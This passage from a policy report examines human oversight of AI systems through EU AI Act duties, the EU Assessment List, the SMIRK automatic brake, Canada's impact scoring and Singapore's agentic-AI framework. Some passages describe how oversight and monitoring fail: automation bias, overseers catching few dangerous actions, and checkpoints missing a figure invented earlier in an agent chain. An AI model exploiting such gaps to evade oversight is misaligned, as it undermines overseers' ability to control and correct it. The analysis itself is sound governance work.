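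They argue that anticipatory oversight fits Article 14 of the AI Act, which would apply to an agent in a high-risk use such as recruitment. An overseer who can compare the agent's actions with the agenda is better able to understand and monitor it, as the Act requires. An agenda written as reasons should make the agent's output easier to interpret. The ability to change the agenda, together with tripwires that hand control to a person, helps meet the requirement that overseers be able to override and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer could be responsible for writing the agenda, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow one. They leave open whether a deployer's agenda could change a system so much that the deployer legally becomes its provider.

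The argument is convincing for understanding and monitoring, but less so for overriding. Changing the agenda can affect future rejection letters, but not one the agent has already sent. Meeting the Act's override requirement still depends on working tripwires or a person who is watching. Baum and colleagues partly accept this, since they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention during operation.

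They also warn that an agenda and a schedule of inspections could become a show for regulators, with nobody in real control. They think the record of agents in use suggests that their conditions aren't yet met. They conclude that an organisation should wait before deploying a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it needs those conditions. That record includes a February 2026 study in which researchers deliberately tried to make agents fail, and newer agents may follow an agenda better. An organisation would have to test this with its own agent and agenda.

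### Harms that these safeguards can't address

Limits can prevent an irreversible harm if somebody foresees it, as when a commander excludes a direction from which friendly aircraft may come. Logs, sampling and appeals can help people find and correct a harm nobody foresaw, provided it is still reversible. None of these safeguards protects against a harm that is both unforeseen and irreversible. If a patient dies because of an unknown fault in a diagnostic tool, good logs can help investigators find the fault, but they can't undo the death.

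Organisations can reduce such harms without knowing their cause. A cap on a trader's total position can limit losses from a typing error, a software fault or a fraud. A hospital could use a new tool on 100 patients before using it on 10,000. This would expose fewer people to an unknown fault, but some of the 100 may still be harmed.

Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively when AI acts autonomously. That seems too strong for frequent mistakes that people can reverse, such as wrongly deleted posts, but it is much more convincing for rare and serious ones. They also explain why the organisation using an AI system may not foresee a risk that others could have foreseen. The developer may keep a known weakness confidential, or two companies' components may be safe separately but dangerous together. Better information sharing would let organisations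 foresee some of these risks.

The safeguards can also miss slow harms, because they work by detecting events. If people stop applying for a benefit because the software's questions humiliate them, no limit is crossed, the log contains no wrong decision and nobody appeals. To discover the harm, the benefits office would have to ask people who never applied.

Nor can any of these safeguards, however reliable, satisfy a law that entitles the affected individual to a decision by a person.

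## Self-assessment questionnaires and how they treat oversight

Before using an AI system, an organisation has to work out which decisions need a person and which it can leave to limits, monitors and later checks. Governments and researchers have published questionnaires to help. Some only record the oversight the organisation has chosen, while in others a high enough score means that a person must make the final decision.

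### The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI developed its Assessment List from a draft in the 2019 Ethics Guidelines. The European Commission tested the draft from June to December 2019, gathering feedback through two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents, and 50 in-depth interviews with companies. The final version, from July 2020, is available as a document and an interactive web page.

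The group recommends that a team with mixed expertise fill in the list, such as developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. Some members can come from outside the organisation. In a benefits office, the front-line member might be the only one who knows how many files an official has to close in a day. The group's examples don't include claimants, though a later part of the list deals with stakeholder participation.

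Before starting on the list, the organisation should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The group suggests asking whether the system discriminates, respects children's rights, protects personal data and respects freedom of expression and assembly. The organisation should also ask whether it has ways to test for and correct such harms. The assessment can reveal problems that no one reviewing single cases could solve. For example, if the benefits software refuses foreign-born claimants more often than others, an official who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice. But the group doesn't tie the assessment's result to any particular form of oversight.

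The group's members "do not offer any guarantee" that a system checked with the Assessment List meets the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and they accept no liability for losses. Organisations may also pick the questions that suit their system and add others, so two companies could both say they had used the list after answering quite different questions.

### The five oversight questions

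Only five of the list's questions come under the heading of human oversight:

1. Is the system self-learning or autonomous, and is it overseen by a human-in-the-loop, a human-on-the-loop or a human-in-command? (The organisation ticks as many as apply.)
2. Have these people had specific training in how to exercise oversight?
3. Are there ways to detect and respond to adverse effects on users or on the people the system affects?
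4. Is there a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
5. Do any specific oversight and control measures reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature?

A course on how to operate the benefits software wouldn't count for the second question, because the officials need to learn when to doubt the software. The third question covers claimants as well as staff, so an office that logs software crashes but has no way to find wrongful refusals should answer no. For the fourth, the office has to consider what happens after somebody presses the button, because the procedure isn't safe if stopping the software also stops everybody's payments.

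The fifth question combines two different problems, autonomy and learning. An automatic brake whose software never changes is autonomous but doesn't learn, so it mainly needs limits on what it may do. A program that recommends decisions to officials and retrains itself every week learns but decides nothing by itself, so it mainly needs fresh testing whenever it changes. An organisation could answer yes because it has taken one kind of measure when its system needs the other.

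Several safeguards that matter for fast systems appear elsewhere in the list. Under technical robustness, the group asks whether the organisation has a duplicate or parallel system in case of faults, and how it will decide whether a changed system needs a new safety review. In a separate question about human autonomy, the group asks for procedures against over-reliance. A team judging the oversight of an automatic brake would have to read all these answers together.

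None of the five questions relates the form of oversight to the system's speed, the harm it could do or whether that harm is reversible. Suppose one benefits office has an official decide every refusal, while another sends refusals automatically and has an official watch them go out. The first ticks human-in-the-loop and the second ticks human-on-the-loop. Both answers are correct, but the list has no rule that would show the second office it chose badly.

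Leaving out a rule for choosing is defensible, because the group wrote one list for everything from shopping websites to medical devices, and a single rule would have been wrong for many of them. A written answer also gives a manager or an auditor something to challenge. But the organisation has to get its rule from elsewhere, such as data protection law or an industry's safety standards.

### The list applied to an emergency brake

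*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies the list to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians. Nobody can supervise the system as it acts. In the study's scenario, a fictional supplier, Company X, is developing SMIRK for a large carmaker.

SMIRK uses a radar to detect objects that the car will hit in less than four seconds, which is about 56 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. When the radar detects one, SMIRK sends a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian.

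The driver doesn't approve the decision to brake and can't abort it. Borg and colleagues therefore classify the oversight as human-on-the-loop, which the expert group defines to include design work. Because the driver can't oversee the system, they consider it crucial that Company X's developers are properly trained to do so.

At a workshop on hazards, the team concluded that needless braking was a greater danger than missing a pedestrian. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but if the car brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. SMIRK therefore has a "safety cage", a runtime monitor that checks for camera images that are unfamiliar or break simple rules such as the laws of physics. If an image is too strange, SMIRK ignores the network's output and prompts the driver to take over.

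With less than four seconds left, the driver can take over only by noticing the danger and braking without help. The safety cage can also prevent one kind of mistake but cause another. A person carrying a large mirror might produce an unusual image, and the cage could then stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on drivers staying alert, which is less certain once they are used to a car that brakes by itself.

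Borg and colleagues discuss this danger under the list's question on over-reliance. They suggest a dashboard light that shows whether SMIRK is ready to intervene. But the carmaker has to make that decision, because it designs the dashboard and has to combine messages from dozens of systems. So Company X can't fully answer the question by itself.

The study covers four planned versions, which differ in what anyone can learn from a mistake:

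| Version | Road conditions | Training | What engineers can examine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK-MVP | Straight road, perfect conditions, one pedestrian | Simulated images only | Nothing, because the car has no connection |
| SMIRK-Local | Hills, curves, varied weather, several pedestrians | Simulated and real images | Nothing, for the same reason |
| SMIRK-Remote | As for SMIRK-Local | Cars upload data nightly, and the company sends out improved networks | Camera images, radar data, SMIRK's output and the state of the car |
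| SMIRK-Federated | Adapts to the particular car | Each car retrains its own network nightly and shares the changes with the fleet | The same recordings |

The study classifies all four versions as human-on-the-loop. This is generous for SMIRK-MVP and SMIRK-Local, since the expert group's definition includes monitoring the system's operation and no data from these cars reaches the engineers. Under Baum and Laux's stricter definition, the human involvement that remains counts only as design. The ticked box doesn't show this difference, but the third question, on detection and response, does, because there is nothing to report for the two unconnected versions.

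Even the connected versions learn more easily from missed pedestrians than from needless braking, the hazard that worried the team most. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the recording will usually show the driver braking or the car hitting something. The data contains no such sign when SMIRK brakes for nothing, so the driver has to report the mistake, perhaps with a button or by voice.

SMIRK-Federated raises a further problem because the network in use is no longer the one engineers tested before the car was sold. Company X could test each new network on a fixed set of recorded scenes before letting it control the brakes. The list's fifth question would prompt a team to consider a check like this, but it doesn't specify how many scenes are enough.

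Borg and colleagues found most of the list usable for driver-assistance systems. They set aside the questions about emotional attachment and addiction, and thought that a supplier alone couldn't deal with the effects on society and the environment. They asked for a less repetitive list, with versions for particular industries and for different stages of a product's life. The evidence is limited to one prototype, developed in a simulator, and the people who assessed it had taken part in its development workshops. It still shows that a team can answer the oversight questions when no driver or operator can intervene.

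### Canada's score and the final decision

Canada's federal government attaches consequences to the answers departments give in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This questionnaire, last updated in May 2026, is compulsory for departments that automate administrative decisions, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also apply when the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer.

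The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final results. It answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The percentage that sets the impact level is normally

*risk points ÷ 169*

If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62 of the 77, it may reduce its risk points by 15%:

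*0.85 × risk points ÷ 169*

The level then determines whether a person has to make the decision. The last column below comes from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
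| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

At levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which people can intervene. Other duties increase with the level as well. Under the 2023 text, staff needed only documentation at level II, but had to complete training courses at level III and repeat them at level IV. A level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Canada's government amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The May 2026 guidance on the questionnaire still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the impact level.

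To see how the scoring works, suppose a federal benefits office assesses software that could approve or refuse claims by itself. These scores are invented, but the maximums are the real ones:

| Risk area | Office's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 32 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 55 |
| **Total** | **90** | **169** |

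The result is 90 ÷ 169, or 53.3%, which puts the software at level III. An official must make the final decision on every claim.

If the office earns 62 mitigation points by consulting claimants' groups, checking its data, keeping an audit trail and setting up an appeal process, its score falls to 76.5 ÷ 169, or 45.3%. That is level II, where the software may decide alone. With 61 points, the score would not have been reduced, and officials would still decide the thousands of claims.

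The 15% reduction in effect puts a number on how much extra testing and governance can make up for less human oversight, a question the European Commission left open in 2019. For a system with between 87 and 99 risk points, good enough safeguards can replace the person, but well above that range no safeguards can. This is clearer than anything in the EU's list, and a department can plan for it. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat doesn't explain in its guidance why it chose 80% and 15%. A claimant with a complicated case might also reasonably prefer an official to an audit trail.

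The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for the risk questions, not knowing an answer can lower the system's risk score. If the benefits office didn't know the answers to two questions that had given it three points each, its total would fall from 90 to 84, or 49.7%, and the software would drop to level II.

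Adding up the points can also hide a serious harm. The Impact area, which covers effects on rights, health and income and whether people can reverse them, is worth 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the maximum for both Impact and Decision would have 60 points, or 35.5%. It would need another 27 from the remaining areas before a person had to make the final decision. Most systems that dangerous would probably get those points, since they tend to use sensitive data and complicated algorithms. A simple program with clean data might not, even if its mistakes caused people to lose their homes. A separate rule that any irreversible harm leads straight to level III would close this gap.

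The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires an outside peer review for systems at levels II to IV, and a reviewer may notice an answer that looks too optimistic. Level I systems need no review, including any that were rated level I because of mistaken answers.

### Singapore's approach to likelihood and severity

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* of 2020 helps organisations choose a form of oversight without adding up points. They consider the likelihood and severity of harm from the system, then choose whether a person decides, a person supervises and takes over when necessary, or the system acts alone. Harm from a shop's product recommendations is unlikely and minor, so the software can act alone. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit may be unlikely, but the harm is severe enough to justify an official's time.

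The two questions are sensible, and they're missing from the oversight part of the EU's list. Like other ways of matching oversight to risk, they don't settle how to oversee the automatic brake, which is dangerous but acts too fast for a driver to approve. An organisation also has to ask whether a person could act at all and whether that person would reduce the harm.

In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents that builds on its 2020 framework, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The new *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by IMDA, the agency that regulates media and telecommunications, says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent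 needs a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | An official approves each message before it goes out |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | Approval before any payment |
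| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | Approval before a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions later | A monthly check of completed work |

The two payment examples are IMDA's own, and the first and last are illustrations. The levels resemble Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, but approval applies to particular actions, so the same agent could need approval to close a claimant's account but not to correct a spelling mistake.

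IMDA also separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what it can do, from its autonomy, meaning its freedom to decide how and when to do it. The distinction is useful because people tend to worry only about autonomy. An agent that plans its own work but can only read files may be safer than one that follows a strict script but can stop payments. For a benefits office, removing an agent's power to stop payments could do more good than adding another approval, and it wouldn't take up officials' time.

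Checkpoints work less well when the mistake happens earlier in the process. IMDA describes a chain of agents in which the first invents a stock figure and later ones order too many or too few goods as a result. A manager approving the purchase would see an order that matches the figure. To catch the mistake, the manager would need to compare the figure with something the agents hadn't produced, such as a shelf count.

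To counter careless approval, the framework recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, because IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable. Auditors could plant errors for staff to catch, as airport security does. IMDA doesn't set a minimum result, so an organisation whose staff caught 14% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's test, would have to decide for itself whether that was enough. The framework also recommends rolling agents out gradually, continuing to monitor them, and helping employees keep the basic skills of their trade.

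### A form for each safeguard, and a scale of maturity

Researchers have recently proposed more detailed forms that make an organisation explain how its oversight is supposed to work. Manheim and Homewood offer one with seven fields, to be completed for each method of oversight or control. The fields can be tried on two of SMIRK's safeguards:

| Field | Safety cage | Analysis of recordings |
|---|---|---|
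| Name | Program that rejects unusual camera images | Engineers' review of braking events |
| Timing and type | Set beforehand; technical control | After the event; oversight |
| Risks it reduces | Braking when no pedestrian is there | Repeated mistakes across the fleet |
| Human involvement | None in the decision; the driver must brake if SMIRK doesn't | Engineers examine the data and change the software |
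| Conditions it depends on | Misleading images look unusual, and drivers stay alert | Cars are connected, and drivers report needless braking |
| How it can fail | The network misreads an ordinary-looking image, or the cage rejects a real pedestrian | Engineers find the fault only after a crash |
| Plan for review | After every change to the network | Every month, and after any collision |

The fifth and sixth fields are the most useful. Company X could record on the EU's list that it has a way to detect and respond to problems, but this form requires it to write that the method depends on a connection. Anyone who reads the form for SMIRK-Local can then see that this condition isn't met.

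To help organisations complete the sixth field, Manheim and Homewood list typical failures for each kind of method. People who approve actions get bored, lose skill or receive too many alerts. Teams that look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it before release may concentrate on the failures that are easiest to test. Managers who review incidents may face pressure to find a harmless cause. Each method also has requirements, such as whistleblower protection if an organisation expects its staff to report problems.

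Manheim and Homewood want organisations to begin this work when they set out what a system must do, because it is hard to add oversight to a finished product. At that stage a team could hold a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why. The form still can't help with a risk that nobody has thought of. Manheim and Homewood accept this, particularly for the most advanced AI systems, and recommend following what other companies learn about their own systems.

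For judging the organisation as a whole, they adapt one part of a maturity model that Microsoft researchers published in 2023. It has five levels, here in shortened form:

1. The team hasn't defined the risks or measured whether its methods address them, and publishes nothing about its controls.
2. The team publicises some safeguards, but they leave out key risks, and it often claims more for them than they achieve.
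3. The team correctly and publicly matches risks to safeguards, but has no complete process that covers and monitors all the important ones.
4. The team also weighs trade-offs and publishes its safeguards along with the model, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. The team covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems, and publishes its safeguards before even internal use. It watches for new uses and prepares for risks that remain.

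Manheim and Homewood regard any controls at level 1 as "safety-washing", which may do extra harm by falsely reassuring people. That is too harsh for some organisations. A small clinic that has never written a risk list would be at level 1 even if its doctors carefully checked every AI-written report and its patients were well protected. A bank may also have good reasons not to publish how it catches fraud.

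A company could also reach a high level by publishing excellent documents and reviewing them on schedule, even if its overseers miss most errors. The levels describe how well an organisation manages and discloses its oversight, so an auditor would still need results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Manheim and Homewood recommend such measurements, although they consider the available ones rudimentary. They haven't tested whether organisations at higher levels have fewer accidents.

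### A template tried in four domains

In the template from Gaube and colleagues, an organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisational setting. It then describes the oversight task, technology, personnel and organisation, and explains how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. An organisation that does this for all three layers of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance) fills in 28 boxes in total, but it may leave out whatever doesn't apply.

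Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. In the hiring example, a system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100% on how well they fit the job. Poor sound causes errors in the transcript, which get worse when the applicant's first language isn't English, so these applicants may receive lower scores.

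The template helps here because it links this fault to specific people. The hiring manager gets a warning about poor sound or transcription errors and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores between groups of applicants and can switch the scoring off. A compliance officer decides whether a reported pattern is unfair. Under the EU's list, the employer could have described all of this as a human-in-the-loop with specific training. But the manager may still have too many applicants and too little time. The completed template includes this risk but not the number of applications one manager can handle.

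Air traffic controllers cannot pause aircraft while they discuss a doubtful warning. The template records what they can do instead, such as changing the AI system's recommendation, checking with a pilot, or turning off one function and going back to manual procedures. Supervisors watch the workload and can split a busy sector between controllers. Oversight works partly because the organisation has prepared for situations that make it much harder. Many organisations have a basic backup that does just enough for every aircraft to land if the main systems fail.

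These trials are modest evidence. The researchers filled in the templates themselves, in small groups with knowledge of each field, and report that this clarified responsibilities and revealed hidden dependencies. They didn't compare organisations that used the template with ones that didn't. Specialists who have just spent a week discussing oversight will also probably give fuller answers than a busy hospital manager. The completed examples vary a good deal (the one on insulin has no compliance layer), and the researchers left them that way to show that the template is flexible.

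That example also poses the most difficult oversight problem of the four. A sensor measures the glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and a program adjusts the insulin pump, often while the patient is asleep. The patient is the main real-time overseer and can override the program, check the reading with a finger-prick test or switch to manual control. But too much insulin can make the patient lose consciousness, leaving them unable to intervene when intervention is most needed. The template lists alarms that grow louder, and parents or other carers who can respond to them. Doctors review the data only every few months unless there is an incident. A patient who lives alone would be the only person listed as real-time personnel, and the system would need an automatic limit on insulin that works without the patient's intervention.

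## Self-assessment as a route to legal compliance

A company that sells benefits software in the EU will soon have to do by law much of what the EU's Assessment List invited it to do. It will have to judge its own system against all the requirements, including human oversight, not just those that suit it, and keep the evidence. If it breaks its duties, a national authority can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

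Much of the 2019 Ethics Guidelines reappears in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The self-assessment procedure comes from EU product law, under which makers of many toys and electrical goods have for decades checked their own products, signed a declaration and attached the CE mark.

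Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that voluntary principles had limited practical effect because they left companies so much discretion. With staff at an Italian bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into a checklist of guiding questions for recruitment systems. A provider may therefore still fill in a questionnaire, but its answers now help show an authority that it has complied with the law.

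### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider first determines whether its system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law requires a third party to assess. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. One listed use is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits.

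The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this step a self-assessment by the provider, supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on the market. The result depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider a reason to describe the purpose narrowly. Under the draft, a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses isn't enough to avoid the high-risk classification if the provider's sales material promotes those uses.

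Splitting a system into harmless-looking parts doesn't help either. Suppose one AI agent extracts a claimant's income from bank statements, another compares it with the legal limit and a third recommends refusing the claim. The European Commission would treat the three agents as a single system, because together they influence the decision.

### The exemption under Article 6(3)

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still exempt it from the high-risk class if the system does only one of the following:

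- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting incomplete claim forms
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as pointing out contradictions in an official's draft decision
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need

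A provider needs to meet only one of the conditions. As the European Commission reads the article, the provider doesn't also have to show that the remaining risk is low, so it is important to read the conditions narrowly. Under the draft, software that sorts documents into fixed folders may qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the labels affect what the official reads. Making a specific recommendation on a claim does not count as preparatory work.

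The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or economic situation. Software that predicts which claimants will commit fraud is therefore high-risk even if it only prepares a file for an official.

A provider can claim the exemption without anyone's approval. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. An authority can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

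The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, shortened the registration. It is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package and is separate from the proposal on automated decisions under the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. Providers no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or summarize their reasons for the exemption. The public can see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. The change saves providers very little work, since they still have to write down their reasons, and it makes a wrong exemption harder for outsiders to spot.

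### Why adding a person doesn't change the class

According to the European Commission, human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system falls under a listed use, so a company cannot take its benefits software out of the high-risk class just by having an official make the final decision. Human involvement matters only as evidence of what the system does, for example that the software checks for contradictions after an official has finished.

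Bauer summarises the draft more narrowly, saying that software remains high-risk if the person reviewing its output can't overturn it. The draft's wording also covers software whose reviewer can overturn the output. The software is still high-risk even if an official has an hour for each claim and full authority to reject its recommendation. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which no longer applies once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision.

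The stricter approach makes sense because oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. If a provider could leave the class by promising oversight, it would also escape the duty to make that oversight effective.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have published them yet. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

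### Internal control

For benefits software, and for most other uses on the list, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment alone. Annex VI calls this "internal control" and sets out three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. This system includes its written procedures for design, testing, data and reporting serious incidents.
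2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of the Act, including those on human oversight.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The Act doesn't set a minimum standard for oversight, such as the share of a system's errors that an official must catch. A careful company could measure that share by planting errors in the system's output, but a careless one would also have followed the procedure if it only recorded that the screen has an "override" button and considered the requirement met. An authority that later inspected the files could still reject that evidence.

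A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose AI model may also lack the facts it needs. Punzi and colleagues warn that a recruitment company may be unable to get enough technical information about such a model to show that its own system complies. An employer using the system may then struggle to oversee it. Under the Act, the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. That should help, but the supplier itself may be unable to explain the model's behaviour.

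If the provider substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A company that retrains its benefits software every week can avoid weekly assessments if it documented beforehand how far the software may change.

### When an outside body has to assess the system

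Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, are the only systems listed in Annex III that can require outside assessment before sale. A provider can still use internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has accepted as a way of meeting the law. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has designated. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

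AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. The head-scan tool, for example, is generally a medical device that needs a notified body, which will check the AI requirements in the same assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The amended *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* text confirms that a manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps this option if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

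| System | Who assesses it before use | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits software | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face identification, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Face identification without them | A notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | 2 December 2027 |
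| Head-scan tool | Usually a notified body for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Automatic brake in a car | A vehicle approval authority | The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly |

The division between the top two groups is hard to justify by possible harm alone. A shop's face-identification system may need an outside assessor, while software that can cause a family to lose its home does not. The Act meets the Commission's 2019 aim of external auditing for benefits software only by letting an authority inspect the system later.

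### The declaration and the deployer's assessment

Once the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for that compliance. It keeps the declaration for ten years. Before putting the system on the market, it also attaches the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. Systems for policing and migration go into a non-public part of the database. Public authorities that use high-risk systems generally have to register their use as well.

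The company still can't know how each office will use its software. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to check people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment has to cover:

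- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and how often and for how long
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The benefits office then reports the result to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need permission to go ahead. The EU's AI Office has to write a template for the questionnaire. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, a deployer can reuse relevant parts of any data protection assessment it has already made under the GDPR. This avoids duplicate work, but that assessment won't necessarily show whether an official has time to read each file.

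Unlike Canada's questionnaire, this one doesn't produce a score that determines whether a person must make the decision. It also doesn't apply to most private employers. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment system may therefore have less protection at a private company than at a public office that uses the same system.

### Standards for human oversight

Article 14 leaves a provider to work out what effective oversight means for its system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then make its own case that the method is good enough.

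The oversight standard is still a draft. It was once part of a larger draft that also covered logging and transparency, but is now a separate document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of this draft, has clauses on the time available to react, overload, and systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also covers the override and stop functions that Article 14 requires, and testing for automation bias.

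These subjects fill several gaps in the EU's voluntary list. A provider that has to establish how much time the overseer has to react will find it harder to claim that a driver oversees a brake that acts within a second. How much the standard improves oversight will depend on details such as what counts as passing the automation-bias test.

DIN collected comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European organisations responsible for the standards, decided they could skip the usual final vote if the consultation on a draft went well. Comments could then not be addressed until the next version, so providers might be able to rely on the bias test for years even if a psychologist pointed out that it was too easy. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

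Nannini and colleagues reported that the most delayed standards were due to be finished in late 2026, which leaves little time for the one on oversight. The quality management standard is further along. Its approval vote closed in June 2026, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) later listed it as not yet harmonised. In the meantime, providers can use advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but following it doesn't give them the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard would.

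### New dates under the Digital Omnibus

The missing standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Under the original Act, these duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council also cited delays in setting up national authorities.

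Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the benefits software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption spares companies from rebuilding products already in use. It also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to delay large improvements, because a thorough redesign of the oversight screen might bring the whole system under the rules. But few AI products stay unchanged for long, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

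The Omnibus also made narrower changes. AI that only helps users, improves performance or adds convenience doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the separate EU law on machines, which the Commission must update with equivalent safety rules by August 2028.

### Driverless cars in the United States and Britain

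Nobody approves each turn of a driverless car's wheel in the United States or Britain, but the two countries differ in who decides whether the car is allowed on the road. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, doesn't approve models before sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

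Those standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, with no general test of how well software drives. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a car without showing that it drives safely. States fill part of this gap. California requires permits for driverless testing and commercial service, and it suspended Cruise's permits after the 2023 crash in San Francisco.

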